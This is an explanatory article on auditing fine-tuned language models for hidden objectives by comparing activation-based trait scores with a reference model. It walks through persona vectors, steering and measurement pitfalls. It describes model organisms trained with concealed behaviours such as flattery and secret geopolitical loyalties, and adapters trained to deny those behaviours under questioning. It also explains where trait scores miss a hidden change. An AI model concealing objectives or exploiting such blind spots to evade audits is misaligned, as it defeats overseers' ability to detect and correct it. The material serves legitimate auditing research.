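# Comparing the internal trait profiles of fine-tuned language models to look for hidden objectives

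## The question and the parts it is built from

Comparing internal trait profiles is a way to find out what further training did to a language model. A model computes its answers using long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can score for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), malice or a readiness to invent facts. These scores may change after a round of training even where the model's answers look the same. Researchers hope such a change could expose a hidden objective, which is roughly a goal that training gave the model, that guides its choices, and that it does not disclose when asked.

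Suppose an auditor has a chat model and three further-trained versions of it, A, B and C, each from a different supplier. One supplier may have trained an undisclosed aim into its version. All three versions answer politely and deny any secret purpose. The auditor runs the same prompts through all four models and computes a sycophancy score from each model's activations. In this invented example, the original scores 2.0, A scores 7.0, B scores 6.0 and C scores 2.0. A and B look suspicious, A slightly more so, and C looks unchanged. Whether these impressions can be trusted depends on how the four models were trained and how the auditor measures sycophancy.

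### Pre-training, post-training and fine-tuning

A language model starts as a network with billions of adjustable weights, which is pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The pre-trained model can continue a document but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) lists three post-training stages for OLMo-3, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimization on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Fine-tuning in the wider sense means any further training on a smaller body of data, including any that the auditor's suppliers did on a finished chat model.

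Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs fewer resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. If a layer multiplies its input x by a d × k weight matrix W₀, the adapted layer computes W₀x + BAx, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀, and can later subtract it to recover the original. For the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, this method cut the stored file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions and the model they share then take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. These small files help explain why an auditor might face many variants of one known original.

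Papers use the phrase "base model" in different ways. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) uses it for the raw pre-trained network. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) use it for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which had already gone through safety training, because they compare it with a fine-tune of itself. A safer term for the checkpoint from which a fine-tune starts, whether raw or already a chat model, is "reference model", and the product of the further training is then the "fine-tuned variant". The distinction matters because an auditor who compared A with the raw pre-trained network would pick up everything that made the original an assistant as well as the supplier's changes.

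Testing an auditing method requires models with a secret that the tester already knows. Researchers call these model organisms, after the flies and mice used in biology. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post from Anthropic researchers, argued for building them on purpose because there was hardly any strong evidence then about AI systems that actively deceive their training process or their operators. The closest real counterpart to the auditor's case is in *AuditBench*, for which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. Their reference model was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. For each model organism, they trained a rank-64 adapter that made it play a fictitious assistant, "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", with one of the behaviours. Half of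 the models were trained on 6,000 chat transcripts, 3,000 of which showed the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 documents about invented evaluations in which PRISM-4 displayed it. Many of the models readily admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the team trained a second adapter to resist questioning and added it to the first.

### From activations to a trait score

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model carries a vector from layer to layer, and each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. This vector is called the residual stream. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) takes the term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In GPT-2-XL, a small model by present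 standards, the vector for each token has 1,600 numbers.

A trait direction, also called a persona vector, is a direction in this space that separates text showing a trait from text not showing it. The common method for computing it subtracts the average activation over text without the trait from the average over text with it. An activation's score for the trait is its projection onto that direction.

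Suppose, for simplicity, that an activation has only two numbers. The first rises when a text agrees with the user, and the second rises when its tone is warm. Activations average (4, 5) for sycophantic answers and (1, 1) for ordinary ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the trait direction (0.6, 0.8). The projection of an activation (a, b) onto this direction is 0.6a + 0.8b. The auditor's four scores could arise as follows.

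| Model | Activation | Shift from reference | Projection | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (2, 1) | none | 2.0 | none |
| A | (5, 5) | (3, 4) | 7.0 | +5.0 |
| B | (2, 6) | (0, 5) | 6.0 | +4.0 |
| C | (6, −2) | (4, −3) | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Each variant moved the same distance, 5, from the reference model. A became more agreeable and warmer. B only became warmer, as a model trained on customer-service transcripts might, but its score rose almost as much because the sycophantic examples happened to be warm too. C now agrees with the user more than any of the others, but it also became colder, and the two changes cancel out in its score. Real models have thousands of coordinates, without such clear labels. With only a handful of trait directions in a space that large, most possible changes to a model leave every score nearly the same.

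A trait profile is the set of a model's projections for several traits on a stated set of prompts. The profile difference is the variant's profile minus the reference model's.

Unlike reading a projection, steering changes the model's activations. The experimenter adds a direction to the residual stream while the model generates text and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Turner and colleagues computed one steering vector from the prompts "Love" and "Hate". Given the opening "I hate you because", the unaltered model continued with an insult and the steered one with a declaration of love. When they added a second vector, for weddings, at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

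### Where trait directions come from

By 2013, arithmetic on word vectors could capture analogies. Work on the activations of large language models gathered pace in 2023, with the steering experiments of Turner and colleagues in August. In October, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) gave the wider approach its name in *Representation Engineering*. They compared their procedure to a brain scan. The experimenter shows the model contrasting material, records its activations and fits a direction to them, which they called a reading vector.

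One result from Zou and colleagues shows why an auditor would want to look at a model's activations. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 29.9% when the test took the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. Choosing answers by the projection of the activations onto a truthfulness direction raised this to between 65.9% and 69.8%, depending on the material used to fit the direction. They concluded that the model often has the correct information internally when it answers wrongly. However, asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words reached 59.2%, and on the 13-billion-parameter version this did about as well as reading activations (50.3%, against 49.6% to 54.2%). So the activations held information that the default answers lacked, and a good question recovered much of it,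 though questions should help least when a model has been trained to withhold something.

In July 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues published a method that turns a plain-language description of a trait into a direction for it, called a persona vector. They demonstrated it on traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and one of its first uses was monitoring fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues have since extended the inventory to 53 traits in two open-weight models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues observe that researchers use "persona", "trait", "role" and "character" interchangeably, and that nobody has yet defined a persona precisely.

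### The inference in five premises

The inference from "A's sycophancy score rose by 5" to "A has a hidden objective" depends on several claims, each of which could be false while the others hold. Concluding that A has a hidden objective requires the first four claims in this list, and concluding that C doesn't have one requires the last as well.

1. In the reference model, the score tracks the trait. It fails if the score moves with something else, such as warmth, while the trait stays put.
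2. The score means the same thing in the fine-tuned variant. Equal scores that go with plainly unequal amounts of the trait in the two models would refute this.
3. The difference exceeds what any comparable fine-tuning would cause. The test is a matched control, a fine-tune with the same recipe and amount of data but without the suspected property; if its scores move as far, the premise is gone.
4. A changed objective explains the difference better than a changed style, topic or role does. Training a model on the style, topic or role alone and getting the same profile difference would count decisively against it.
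5. A hidden objective would have shown up in the profile. A single model organism with a known hidden objective and an unmoved profile refutes this as a general rule.

Researchers usually support the claim that a score tracks its trait by steering, which is stronger evidence than correlation. Zou and colleagues rank four kinds of evidence. A direction that predicts a trait shows only correlation, while one that changes behaviour when added shows a causal effect. Removing the direction tests whether it is necessary for the trait, and restoring it after removal tests whether it is sufficient. Most published directions have passed at most the first two tests. Zeng and colleagues caution that even a vector that steers successfully may not be the only or the complete representation of its trait. Small samples are also a risk. Zou and colleagues report that their method occasionally picked up superficial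 features that the example texts happened to share, as happened with variant B.

It is only partly plausible that a score keeps its meaning after further training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions from very early in OLMo-3's pre-training and found that they still steered the finished chat model towards the same traits, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training. Steering evidently still works with a misalignment of that size, but measurement becomes inaccurate, because a shift of 5 along one direction registers as only 1.5 along another with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to it. An early comparison by Zou and colleagues also suggests that the same measurement can be more accurate in one of two related models than in the other. Their truthfulness reading stayed accurate through the middle and late layers of a Llama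 2 chat model but often weakened in the later layers of its raw pre-trained counterpart.

A matched control is needed because even harmless fine-tuning leaves traces in a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the change in activations contains information about the subject of the training data. From that change alone, without questioning the model, an automated investigator worked out that a model had learned a preference for cats. The auditor should therefore expect a nonzero difference from all three suppliers, honest or not, and only its size or pattern relative to honest fine-tunes can count as evidence of a hidden objective.

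Even an unusual difference can have more than one explanation. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues trained every AuditBench model to play the role of PRISM-4 and prompted it in that role during testing. An auditor who compared such a model with plain Llama would measure the effects of the role and the hidden behaviour together, and either could cause a high score for self-promotion. Comparing the model with one fine-tuned to play PRISM-4 without any hidden behaviour would separate the two effects.

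Clearing a model is harder, because the auditor must rely on an absence of evidence. Some AuditBench behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary conversations. Others, such as a secret loyalty to a country, may surface only in particular contexts, and prompts that never touch on geopolitics may not reveal them. The list of traits may also be too narrow. A loyalty need not make a model more sycophantic, malicious or prone to invention, and if it doesn't, the scores for those traits will miss it, just as the sycophancy score missed C.

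The two verdicts are unequal, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one in ten such fine-tunes has a hidden objective, and a rise as large as A's occurs in 60% of those and 20% of the rest. The probability of a hidden objective then goes from 10% to 25% for A, which shows the rise, and from 10% to about 5% for C, which doesn't. Matched controls can estimate the 20%, which would have to be lower to turn a suspicion about A into a finding. The 60% has to be estimated from model organisms, and it would need to be close to 100% before an unchanged profile could clear C.

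## How a trait profile is measured and compared

The auditor computed the scores for A, B and C by projecting one activation per model onto one direction. In practice, an auditor has to choose the instructions that produce the direction, the responses to keep, the layer to read, the text each model processes and the units of the score. Two teams that choose differently can get different results when they compare the profiles of the same two models.

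### Extracting a trait direction

Later teams have kept the general method of Chen, Arditi and colleagues but changed the details. A capable language model first turns a short description of the trait into test materials. The prompt published in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) asks for five pairs of opposed instructions, 40 questions and a marking scheme. For impoliteness, one instruction tells the model to be harsh and not to soften its language, while its opposite tells the model to stay polite even when giving its true opinion. The questions must not ask for the trait openly. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, test for evil with a question about a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.

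The model answers the questions with each kind of instruction in its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Moskvoretskii and colleagues combine 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction, for 100 prompts per trait.

Models sometimes ignore the instruction, and those responses would blur the contrast. A second language model, the judge, therefore scores each response from 0 to 100 on both the trait and coherence. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and kept only responses that scored above 50 on both. Two human raters each agreed with this judge on 91% of comparisons, but the comparisons were easy because each paired a response the judge had scored below 20 with one it had scored above 70. When the team repeated the extraction with a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the new directions had cosine similarities of at least 0.93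 with the old ones, so the choice of judge seems to matter little for these traits.

For each response that survives, the experimenter records the residual stream at one layer for every token of the response and averages over the tokens. Call this average h(x) for a response x. The trait direction is the difference between two means:

v = (mean of h(x) over responses that show the trait) − (mean of h(x) over responses that do not)

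The subtraction removes what both sets of responses share, such as the questions and the language, but keeps any systematic difference between them. This is why the auditor's sycophancy direction also included warmth.

Every layer yields its own direction, so the experimenter must pick one. Lu and colleagues mostly use the middle layer. Zeng and colleagues tried five layers, and the best one for steering was most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. A fine-tuned variant has the same layers as its reference model, so an auditor can read both at the same depth. Most of this work selects layers by how well steering works, but the best layer for steering may not be the best one for reading.

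To check a finished direction by steering, Moskvoretskii and colleagues add it to the activation h in this form:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and c sets the strength. With c = 0.5, the value they used for three of four traits in the pre-trained OLMo-3, the push is half as long as a typical activation. A push of that size might disturb any model, so they ran two controls. One replaced v with a random direction of the same length. The other reassigned the labels "shows the trait" and "does not" by coin flip and recomputed the difference of means. The real directions changed the judged trait 3 to 10 times as much as the controls did.

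These controls rule out that any large push, or any difference computed from the same responses, would have the same effect. The effect could still come from a property that accompanies the trait, such as warmth, because shuffling the labels removes the contrast in both.

### Adapting the recipe to pre-trained models

Raw pre-trained models do not reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced the system prompt with a description of a character called Alex. In the version for evil, Alex "operates with a chillingly clear intent: to cause harm". The team rewrote each question as the opening of a sentence about him, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside", and had the model continue the text. They cut each continuation off at 64 tokens because pre-trained models do not learn to end an answer. The filtering and arithmetic stayed the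 same.

The team then tried two other formats for evil, a short dialogue in which Alex speaks next and a story that the model continues. The filter passed 72% of the pairs from the description format, 28% from stories and 14% from dialogues. Each format gave a direction that steered the pre-trained OLMo-3 towards evil in all three formats, with average gains of 10 to 13 points on the judge's scale. Yet the cosine similarity between any two directions was below 0.5. The direction from descriptions also produced more retaliation for wounded pride, while the one from dialogues produced more harm in the name of an ideal.

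Suppose an auditor extracts one direction from a pre-trained model with the Alex format and another from its chat version with a system prompt. The similarity between them may well be 0.5, but this would not be evidence that training moved the direction, because changing the format within a single model can have as large an effect. The auditor can address this by using the Alex format for both models or by feeding both the same responses. Lu and colleagues took the second approach with Gemma 2 27B, recording the pre-trained model's activations on text that the chat version had written. The pre-trained model then does not need to be able to follow instructions, but the experiment tests only how it represents such text, and it might never write anything similar.

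### From directions to a profile

Let R be the reference model and F the fine-tuned variant. For a trait k with direction v scaled to length 1, and a set of texts t, the score of model M is the average projection of its activations:

p(M, t) = mean over the texts in t of ⟨h(M, text), v⟩

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, the operation behind 0.6a + 0.8b in the auditor's example. If each model answers the same prompts in its own words, producing texts tR and tF, the profile difference for each trait is:

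d = p(F, tF) − p(R, tR)

The zero point of a score has no meaning in itself, because a model's activations on ordinary text give some score on any trait. A sycophancy score of 2.0 for the original chat model therefore does not mean that the model is slightly sycophantic. Subtracting this score from the fine-tuned model's score removes the offset and leaves the change.

The scores in a profile are also not independent. If the directions for sycophancy and warmth have a cosine similarity of 0.6, a shift of 5 along one raises the score on the other by 3. Lu and colleagues extracted directions for 240 traits and found that four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variance among them in both Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, while Llama 3.3 70B required seven. The largest dimension ran from traits such as calm and conscientious to traits such as flippant and bitter. A fine-tune that raises 30 scores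 may therefore have made only one underlying change to the model.

*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) uses regression to deal with such overlap. It takes three directions for components of empathy, predicts each from the other two and keeps only the remainder, which is specific to that component. If an auditor did the same with a long list of traits, the remainders might be too small to measure reliably.

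### Choices that change the difference

In a fixed-direction comparison, the auditor extracts directions from the reference model and uses them for both models. A refitted-direction comparison extracts them afresh in each. Write vR and vF for the two directions and hR and hF for the average activations. The refitted difference is then the fixed one plus an extra term:

⟨hF, vF⟩ − ⟨hR, vR⟩ = ⟨hF − hR, vR⟩ + ⟨hF, vF − vR⟩

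The extra term can be nonzero even if the activations have not moved. Suppose a variant keeps the original's activation of (2, 1), but the trait direction extracted from the variant is (0.8, 0.6) instead of (0.6, 0.8). The score rises from 2.0 to 2.2 only because the direction changed. Fixed directions avoid this artefact, but they may miss much of the trait if training changed how the model represents it.

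A model's trait directions can differ even without training. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* re-extracted trait directions while prompting the model to play different characters, and found that the representation of a trait such as assertiveness differed materially between characters. Directions refit in a variant that has taken on a new role may therefore reflect the role as well as the trait. Running both comparisons requires little beyond the second extraction. Where they disagree, the extra term measures the size of the disagreement but not its cause.

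The auditor must also decide which tokens to read activations from. Response tokens show the model while it is answering, but two models that write different answers are processing different words. At the end of the prompt, just before the answer starts, both have processed identical text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reads activations there, at the tag that opens the assistant's turn. Its experiments fine-tune a student model on filtered outputs of a teacher whose system prompt gave it a trait. To test whether the student has absorbed the trait, the researchers run the original model and the student on the same prompts, with a neutral system prompt for both, and average the shift in activations. They compare this shift with the one that the trait prompt produces in the original model. Reading before the answer removes differences in wording but may miss a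 trait that emerges only during the answer. In a long conversation, each model's replies become part of its next prompt, so the wording differs again unless the auditor supplies the same earlier answers to both models.

Trait scores also depend on the choice of units. A raw projection grows if the whole activation gets longer, even if its direction stays the same. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that typical activation lengths varied widely between checkpoints of OLMo-3, especially early in pre-training, and scaled their steering to compensate. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* instead scales the trait score, using the cosine similarity between the average response activation and the trait direction, which is the projection divided by the activation's length. The subliminal-learning experiments divide by the length of the shift, which gives the share of the change that lies along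 the trait. The three scores for the auditor's invented models are as follows.

| Model | Raw projection | Cosine of activation with trait | Cosine of shift with trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.0 | 0.89 | none |
| A | 7.0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| B | 6.0 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

C's raw score did not change, but its cosine score fell by almost two thirds. The activation grew longer in a direction unrelated to the score, so the same projection became a smaller fraction of its length. An auditor who saw only the cosine scores would conclude that C had become much less sycophantic and would see little change in A and B. The cosine of the shift ranks the variants sensibly here, but it ignores the shift's size, so a trivial change that happened to point along the trait would score as high as A's. The raw difference is the easiest to interpret for a light fine-tune of a chat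 model, where activation lengths probably change little. Reporting those lengths next to the raw difference lets a reader check whether they did.

### Separating changed text from changed processing

When each model reads its own responses, the profile difference mixes two effects. The variant may write different text, and it may represent the same text differently. A simple identity separates them. Add and subtract p(R, tF), the reference model's score when it reads the variant's responses:

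p(F, tF) − p(R, tR) = [p(F, tF) − p(R, tF)] + [p(R, tF) − p(R, tR)]

The left bracket compares two models processing the same text, so any difference must come from their internals. A difference in the right bracket can be explained by the text alone, because the same model processes both texts. Computing p(R, tF) requires teacher forcing, in which the experimenter supplies the response tokens and the model processes them without generating its own.

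Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reference model scores 1.0 on its own responses and 2.2 on the variant's, and that the variant scores 2.5 on its own. The change in text accounts for 1.2 of the total difference of 1.5, and the change in internal processing accounts for the other 0.3.

The distinction matters for finding hidden objectives because a person or a judge model could have discovered most of the 1.2 by reading the responses, and only the 0.3 requires access to the variant's activations. If a variant answers exactly as the reference model does, the text part is zero, so only the internal part could show anything that training hid. However, the internal part doesn't measure concealment, because training like B's could make a model that hides nothing represent every text as somewhat warmer.

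The split also depends on which text the auditor holds fixed. The identity works equally well with p(F, tR), the variant's score on the reference model's responses. Suppose this score is 1.8.

| | Reads the reference model's responses | Reads the variant's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Variant | 1.8 | 2.5 |

Comparing the models on the reference model's responses gives an internal part of 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8 and a text part of 2.5 − 1.8 = 0.7. The total is still 1.5, but more than half of it is now internal, compared with a fifth before. Both splits are valid. The variant represents ordinary text quite differently from the reference model but sycophantic text only a little differently, and no single number can express both facts. Averaging the splits gives 0.55 for the internal part and 0.95 for the text part, but averaging is only a convention. Publishing all four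 scores is more informative than either split.

Both versions make at least one model process text that it would not have written, and some of the resulting difference may reflect that mismatch. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reduces this problem. The model first writes one response per question under a neutral system prompt that names no speaker. It then processes that response twice, once under each of two system prompts that describe the speaker in opposite ways, and the researchers average its activations over the response. Because the response is the same both times, the difference in activations must come from the system prompts.

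That experiment compares two framings within one model, but an auditor could apply the same idea to two models by giving both a set of responses that neither wrote. These neutral responses may be too bland to touch on the trait, however. Sampling also adds noise, which the auditor can estimate by having the reference model answer the prompts twice and computing the text part between the two sets of answers. This should be close to zero. If the variant's text part is no larger, the auditor should not interpret it.

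### An audit of 53 traits

In July 2026, Zeng and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba, and gpt-oss-20b, using the longest list of traits yet chosen from outside literature for this purpose. The list has 17 traits of clinicians, 19 general ones, 8 of primary-school teachers and 9 of AI agents. Zeng and colleagues measured how strongly each model showed a trait unprompted and how much steering could add, instead of comparing projections. For every trait, a judge scored the model's responses from 0 to 100 at five layers and six steering strengths, including zero. The researchers then assigned three labels based on the baseline score without steering and the average gain at maximum strength.

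| Label | Baseline | Gain from steering |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | at least 70 | at most 10 |
| Steerable | below 70 | at least 10, rising with strength at one layer or more |
| Intractable | below 70 | at most 10, or no usable direction at all |

All nine agent traits, such as resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. The models differed more on the 19 general traits. Qwen3-8B had 16 steerable and 3 natural, while gpt-oss-20b had 7 steerable, 7 natural and 4 intractable, with evil treated separately. Moving the baseline threshold up or down by 5 points changed no labels. Moving the gain threshold to 5 or 15 changed up to 10 labels per model, so individual labels near that threshold mean little.

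For the clinician traits, a psychologist from a psychiatry department who had not seen the results sorted the 17 into 7 desirable and 10 undesirable. Both models had the same six natural traits, including empathy and epistemic humility, and all six were on the desirable list. The one mismatch was an exploratory stance, which the psychologist wanted only in moderation. Zeng and colleagues take the agreement on 16 of 17 as evidence that a model's defaults follow the norms of its training. This evidence is weaker than the ratio suggests, because they relied on a single psychologist, as they acknowledge, and many of the trait names imply disapproval, such as "premature reassurance", "excessive validation" and "over-pathologizing". A chat model trained to be helpful, a judge model and a psychologist could all be expected to treat those as undesirable. The judge was also gpt-oss-20b, one of the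 two models being tested.

A full sweep took about 13 hours per trait on one graphics processor, so the team looked for a shortcut. They scored 20 to 40 unsteered responses and noted whether the model refused to produce examples. This predicted the label for 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. An auditor could therefore recover most of the labels without access to the model's internals, which suggests that the labels describe behaviour more than internals. Zeng and colleagues leave to future work whether the labels change after fine-tuning. Their audit could be used to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, but they did not make that comparison.

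Their case study of evil used a fine-tune because the original model, gpt-oss-20b, refused when the word "evil" appeared in its system prompt, which left no trait-showing responses to average. They turned to AMORAL-GPT-OSS, a public fine-tune of gpt-oss-20b that puts completing the task above honesty and consent. Its positive responses had an average evil score of 56, and its negative responses averaged 4. When they added the resulting direction to the activations of the original gpt-oss-20b, its average evil score reached 62 at the best setting. Individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44, partly because the model still refused at times. In those cases it began to reason towards a harmful answer and then returned to its safety policy.

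This result complicates the fixed-direction comparison, which assumes that the directions can be extracted from the reference model. Safety training may make that impossible for the traits an auditor most wants to track. A direction from a fine-tuned model can be used instead, and its effect on the original model suggests that the two models share some of the relevant structure. However, Zeng and colleagues did not run the random and shuffled controls, and successful steering does not establish that a projection onto this direction measures the same thing in both models.

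### Roles instead of traits

In January 2026, Lu and colleagues asked how far a model is from its usual character, instead of starting from a list of traits. They chose 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan. For each role, they combined five system prompts with the same 240 questions to get 1,200 responses. A judge sorted these by whether the model had played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers averaged the activations over the qualifying responses to get the role's vector. They used the same questions with neutral system prompts, or none, to get a vector for the default Assistant, the character that post-training teaches a chat model to play.

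In all three models they studied, the main dimension of variation among the role vectors ran from fantastical characters at one end to roles such as reviewer and analyst at the other. The default Assistant lay close to the second end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis directly, by subtraction:

Assistant Axis = (mean activation as the default Assistant) − (mean of the vectors for fully played roles)

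At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the main dimension was above 0.71 in every model. They recommend the subtraction for repeating the work, because the largest dimension in a new model might be something else.

Steering experiments support their interpretation of the axis. Pushing activations away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to give themselves names and life histories, and in Llama and Gemma a strong push produced mystical, theatrical prose. Pushing activations towards the Assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that ask the model to play a malicious character.

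The axis gives an auditor a score that does not depend on guessing the right trait. The score measures how far a model has moved from the default Assistant, but gives little information about what it has moved towards. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the Assistant, though the demon was more likely to help with a harmful request. Across roles, the position on the axis after one turn correlated only moderately (between 0.39 and 0.52) with harmful answers on the next. A variant trained to play PRISM-4, or any other named character, could move along the axis without having any hidden behaviour, and fine-tunes that become broadly harmful may also shift in role. The dimensions of the role space covered only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat responses, so the score could also miss a change in the remainder.

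The axis also shows how much a score can depend on the prompts. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code or editing, and drifted away when a user confided emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next response fell on the axis. If an auditor tested the reference model on coding questions and a variant on personal ones, their scores could differ greatly even if the two models were identical.

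Lu and colleagues also tested whether the axis exists before post-training. When the pre-trained Gemma 2 27B processed the chat version's role-play responses, the three main dimensions of its role space had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. The vectors for individual roles had similarities above 0.99, but each vector is a plain average, so some of that agreement may come from what all responses have in common. The team also steered the pre-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with the axis from their chat versions. Given the opening "My job is to", the steered models described the work of therapists or consultants more often and a religious purpose less often.

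Anthropic's public summary states that the team also extracted the axis from pre-trained versions of "some of these models" and found it very similar. The paper reports doing this only for Gemma, using text written by the chat model. The pre-trained Gemma evidently distinguishes the Assistant from other characters in the text it processes, and the steering results suggest that at this stage the axis mainly represents helpful human professions. Lu and colleagues interpret its association with being an AI as developing later, during post-training. An auditor who compared a chat model with its pre-trained version along this axis could therefore obtain two valid projections onto nearly the same direction that measure somewhat different things.

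## Whether a trait direction means the same thing in both models

In a fixed-direction comparison, the auditor projects A's activations onto a direction from the original model. This assumes that a score of 7.0 indicates as much sycophancy in A as in the original. Psychologists rely on the same assumption, called measurement invariance, when they take a questionnaire that works in one country and use it in another.

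### Measurement invariance

A test is measurement invariant if people with the same level of a trait get the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, write the condition as:

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x is the score, w is the trait level, v is the group, and F is the cumulative distribution of scores. Once you know the trait level, learning the group should not change the score you predict.

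A test can produce plausible numbers even when it doesn't measure the same trait in both of the groups it compares. Sühr and colleagues gave a 50-item personality questionnaire to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and compared the results with those of about a million people. Some items ask about a trait and others about its opposite, such as extraversion and introversion. Once the scoring reverses the opposite items, both kinds should give similar averages, and in people the gap between them is close to zero. On a five-point scale, the gap was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models, because the models tended to agree with both an item and its opposite. Their extraversion scores therefore mix extraversion with a tendency to agree. Two checkpoints of one language model have far more in common than a language model and a person, so a trait direction may well mean the same thing in both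 checkpoints, but researchers still need to check that it does.

With an intercept added, the simplest equation that Sühr and colleagues give for a test is:

s = τ + λw + ε

A text's score on a trait direction is its projection, s = τ + λw + ε, where w is how strongly the text shows the trait. The intercept τ is the score of a text that doesn't show the trait, the loading λ is how much the score rises per unit of the trait, and ε covers everything else. Psychologists call equal loadings in both groups metric invariance, and equal loadings plus equal intercepts scalar invariance. With metric invariance alone, an auditor can measure how much more sycophantic one text is than another within each model, but can't compare a score in A with a score in the original. A profile difference compares scores between the two models, so it needs scalar invariance.

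### Rotation, translation, rescaling and loss

Fine-tuning can rotate a model's activations, translate them (add the same vector to all of them), rescale them, or destroy the information that distinguishes texts with the trait from texts without it. In the earlier two-number example, activations average (1, 1) for ordinary answers and (4, 5) for sycophantic ones, and the trait direction is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the auditor runs the same answers through a fine-tuned variant with only one of these four changes. Their scores on the original direction can change even though the text is exactly as sycophantic as before.

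| Change in the variant | Ordinary answers | Sycophantic answers | Gap | Average of the two | Profile difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Rotation by 37° | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | −0.9 |
| Translation by 3 along the direction | 4.4 | 9.4 | 5.0 | 6.9 | +3.0 |
| Rescaling by a factor of 2 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 10.0 | 7.8 | +3.9 |
| Loss (both kinds collapse to their midpoint) | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

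If ordinary answers count as w = 0 and sycophantic ones as w = 1, the intercept is the score for ordinary answers and the loading is the gap between the two scores. Rotation turns the difference between the two kinds of answer away from the fixed direction, so the gap is multiplied by the cosine of the angle, here 0.8. Rescaling doubles both scores and the gap between them. Loss removes the gap but leaves the average over this balanced set unchanged. An auditor who looked only at the profile difference would then conclude that nothing had happened, although the direction no longer measures anything in the variant.

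Translation adds 3.0 to every score and does not change the gap. Researchers often judge a detector by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the trait scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Adding the same amount to every score cannot change which of two texts scores higher, so translation does not change the AUC. However, a threshold of 3.9, halfway between the original averages, would now class the typical ordinary answer as sycophantic. The scores still separate the two kinds of text perfectly, but a given score no longer indicates the same level of sycophancy.

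A translation is also the signal the auditor is looking for. A model trained to flatter might represent every text as somewhat more sycophantic, which would raise all its scores by a similar amount. Training that only made the model warmer, as with B, would do the same. The auditor can't tell from the scores alone whether the variant has more of the trait or the scale has a new zero point, and so needs other evidence, such as the variant's behaviour or the size of the shift in a matched control.

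### Directions that survive post-training

OLMo-3 trait directions from the first 0.22% of pre-training still steered the finished chat model, even though their cosine similarity with the final directions was only about 0.3.

Steering can still work despite such a mismatch because the push is large. If a push is half as long as a typical activation and has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the better direction, its component along that direction is still 15% of a typical activation's length. Reading a score involves no such push to compensate for the mismatch.

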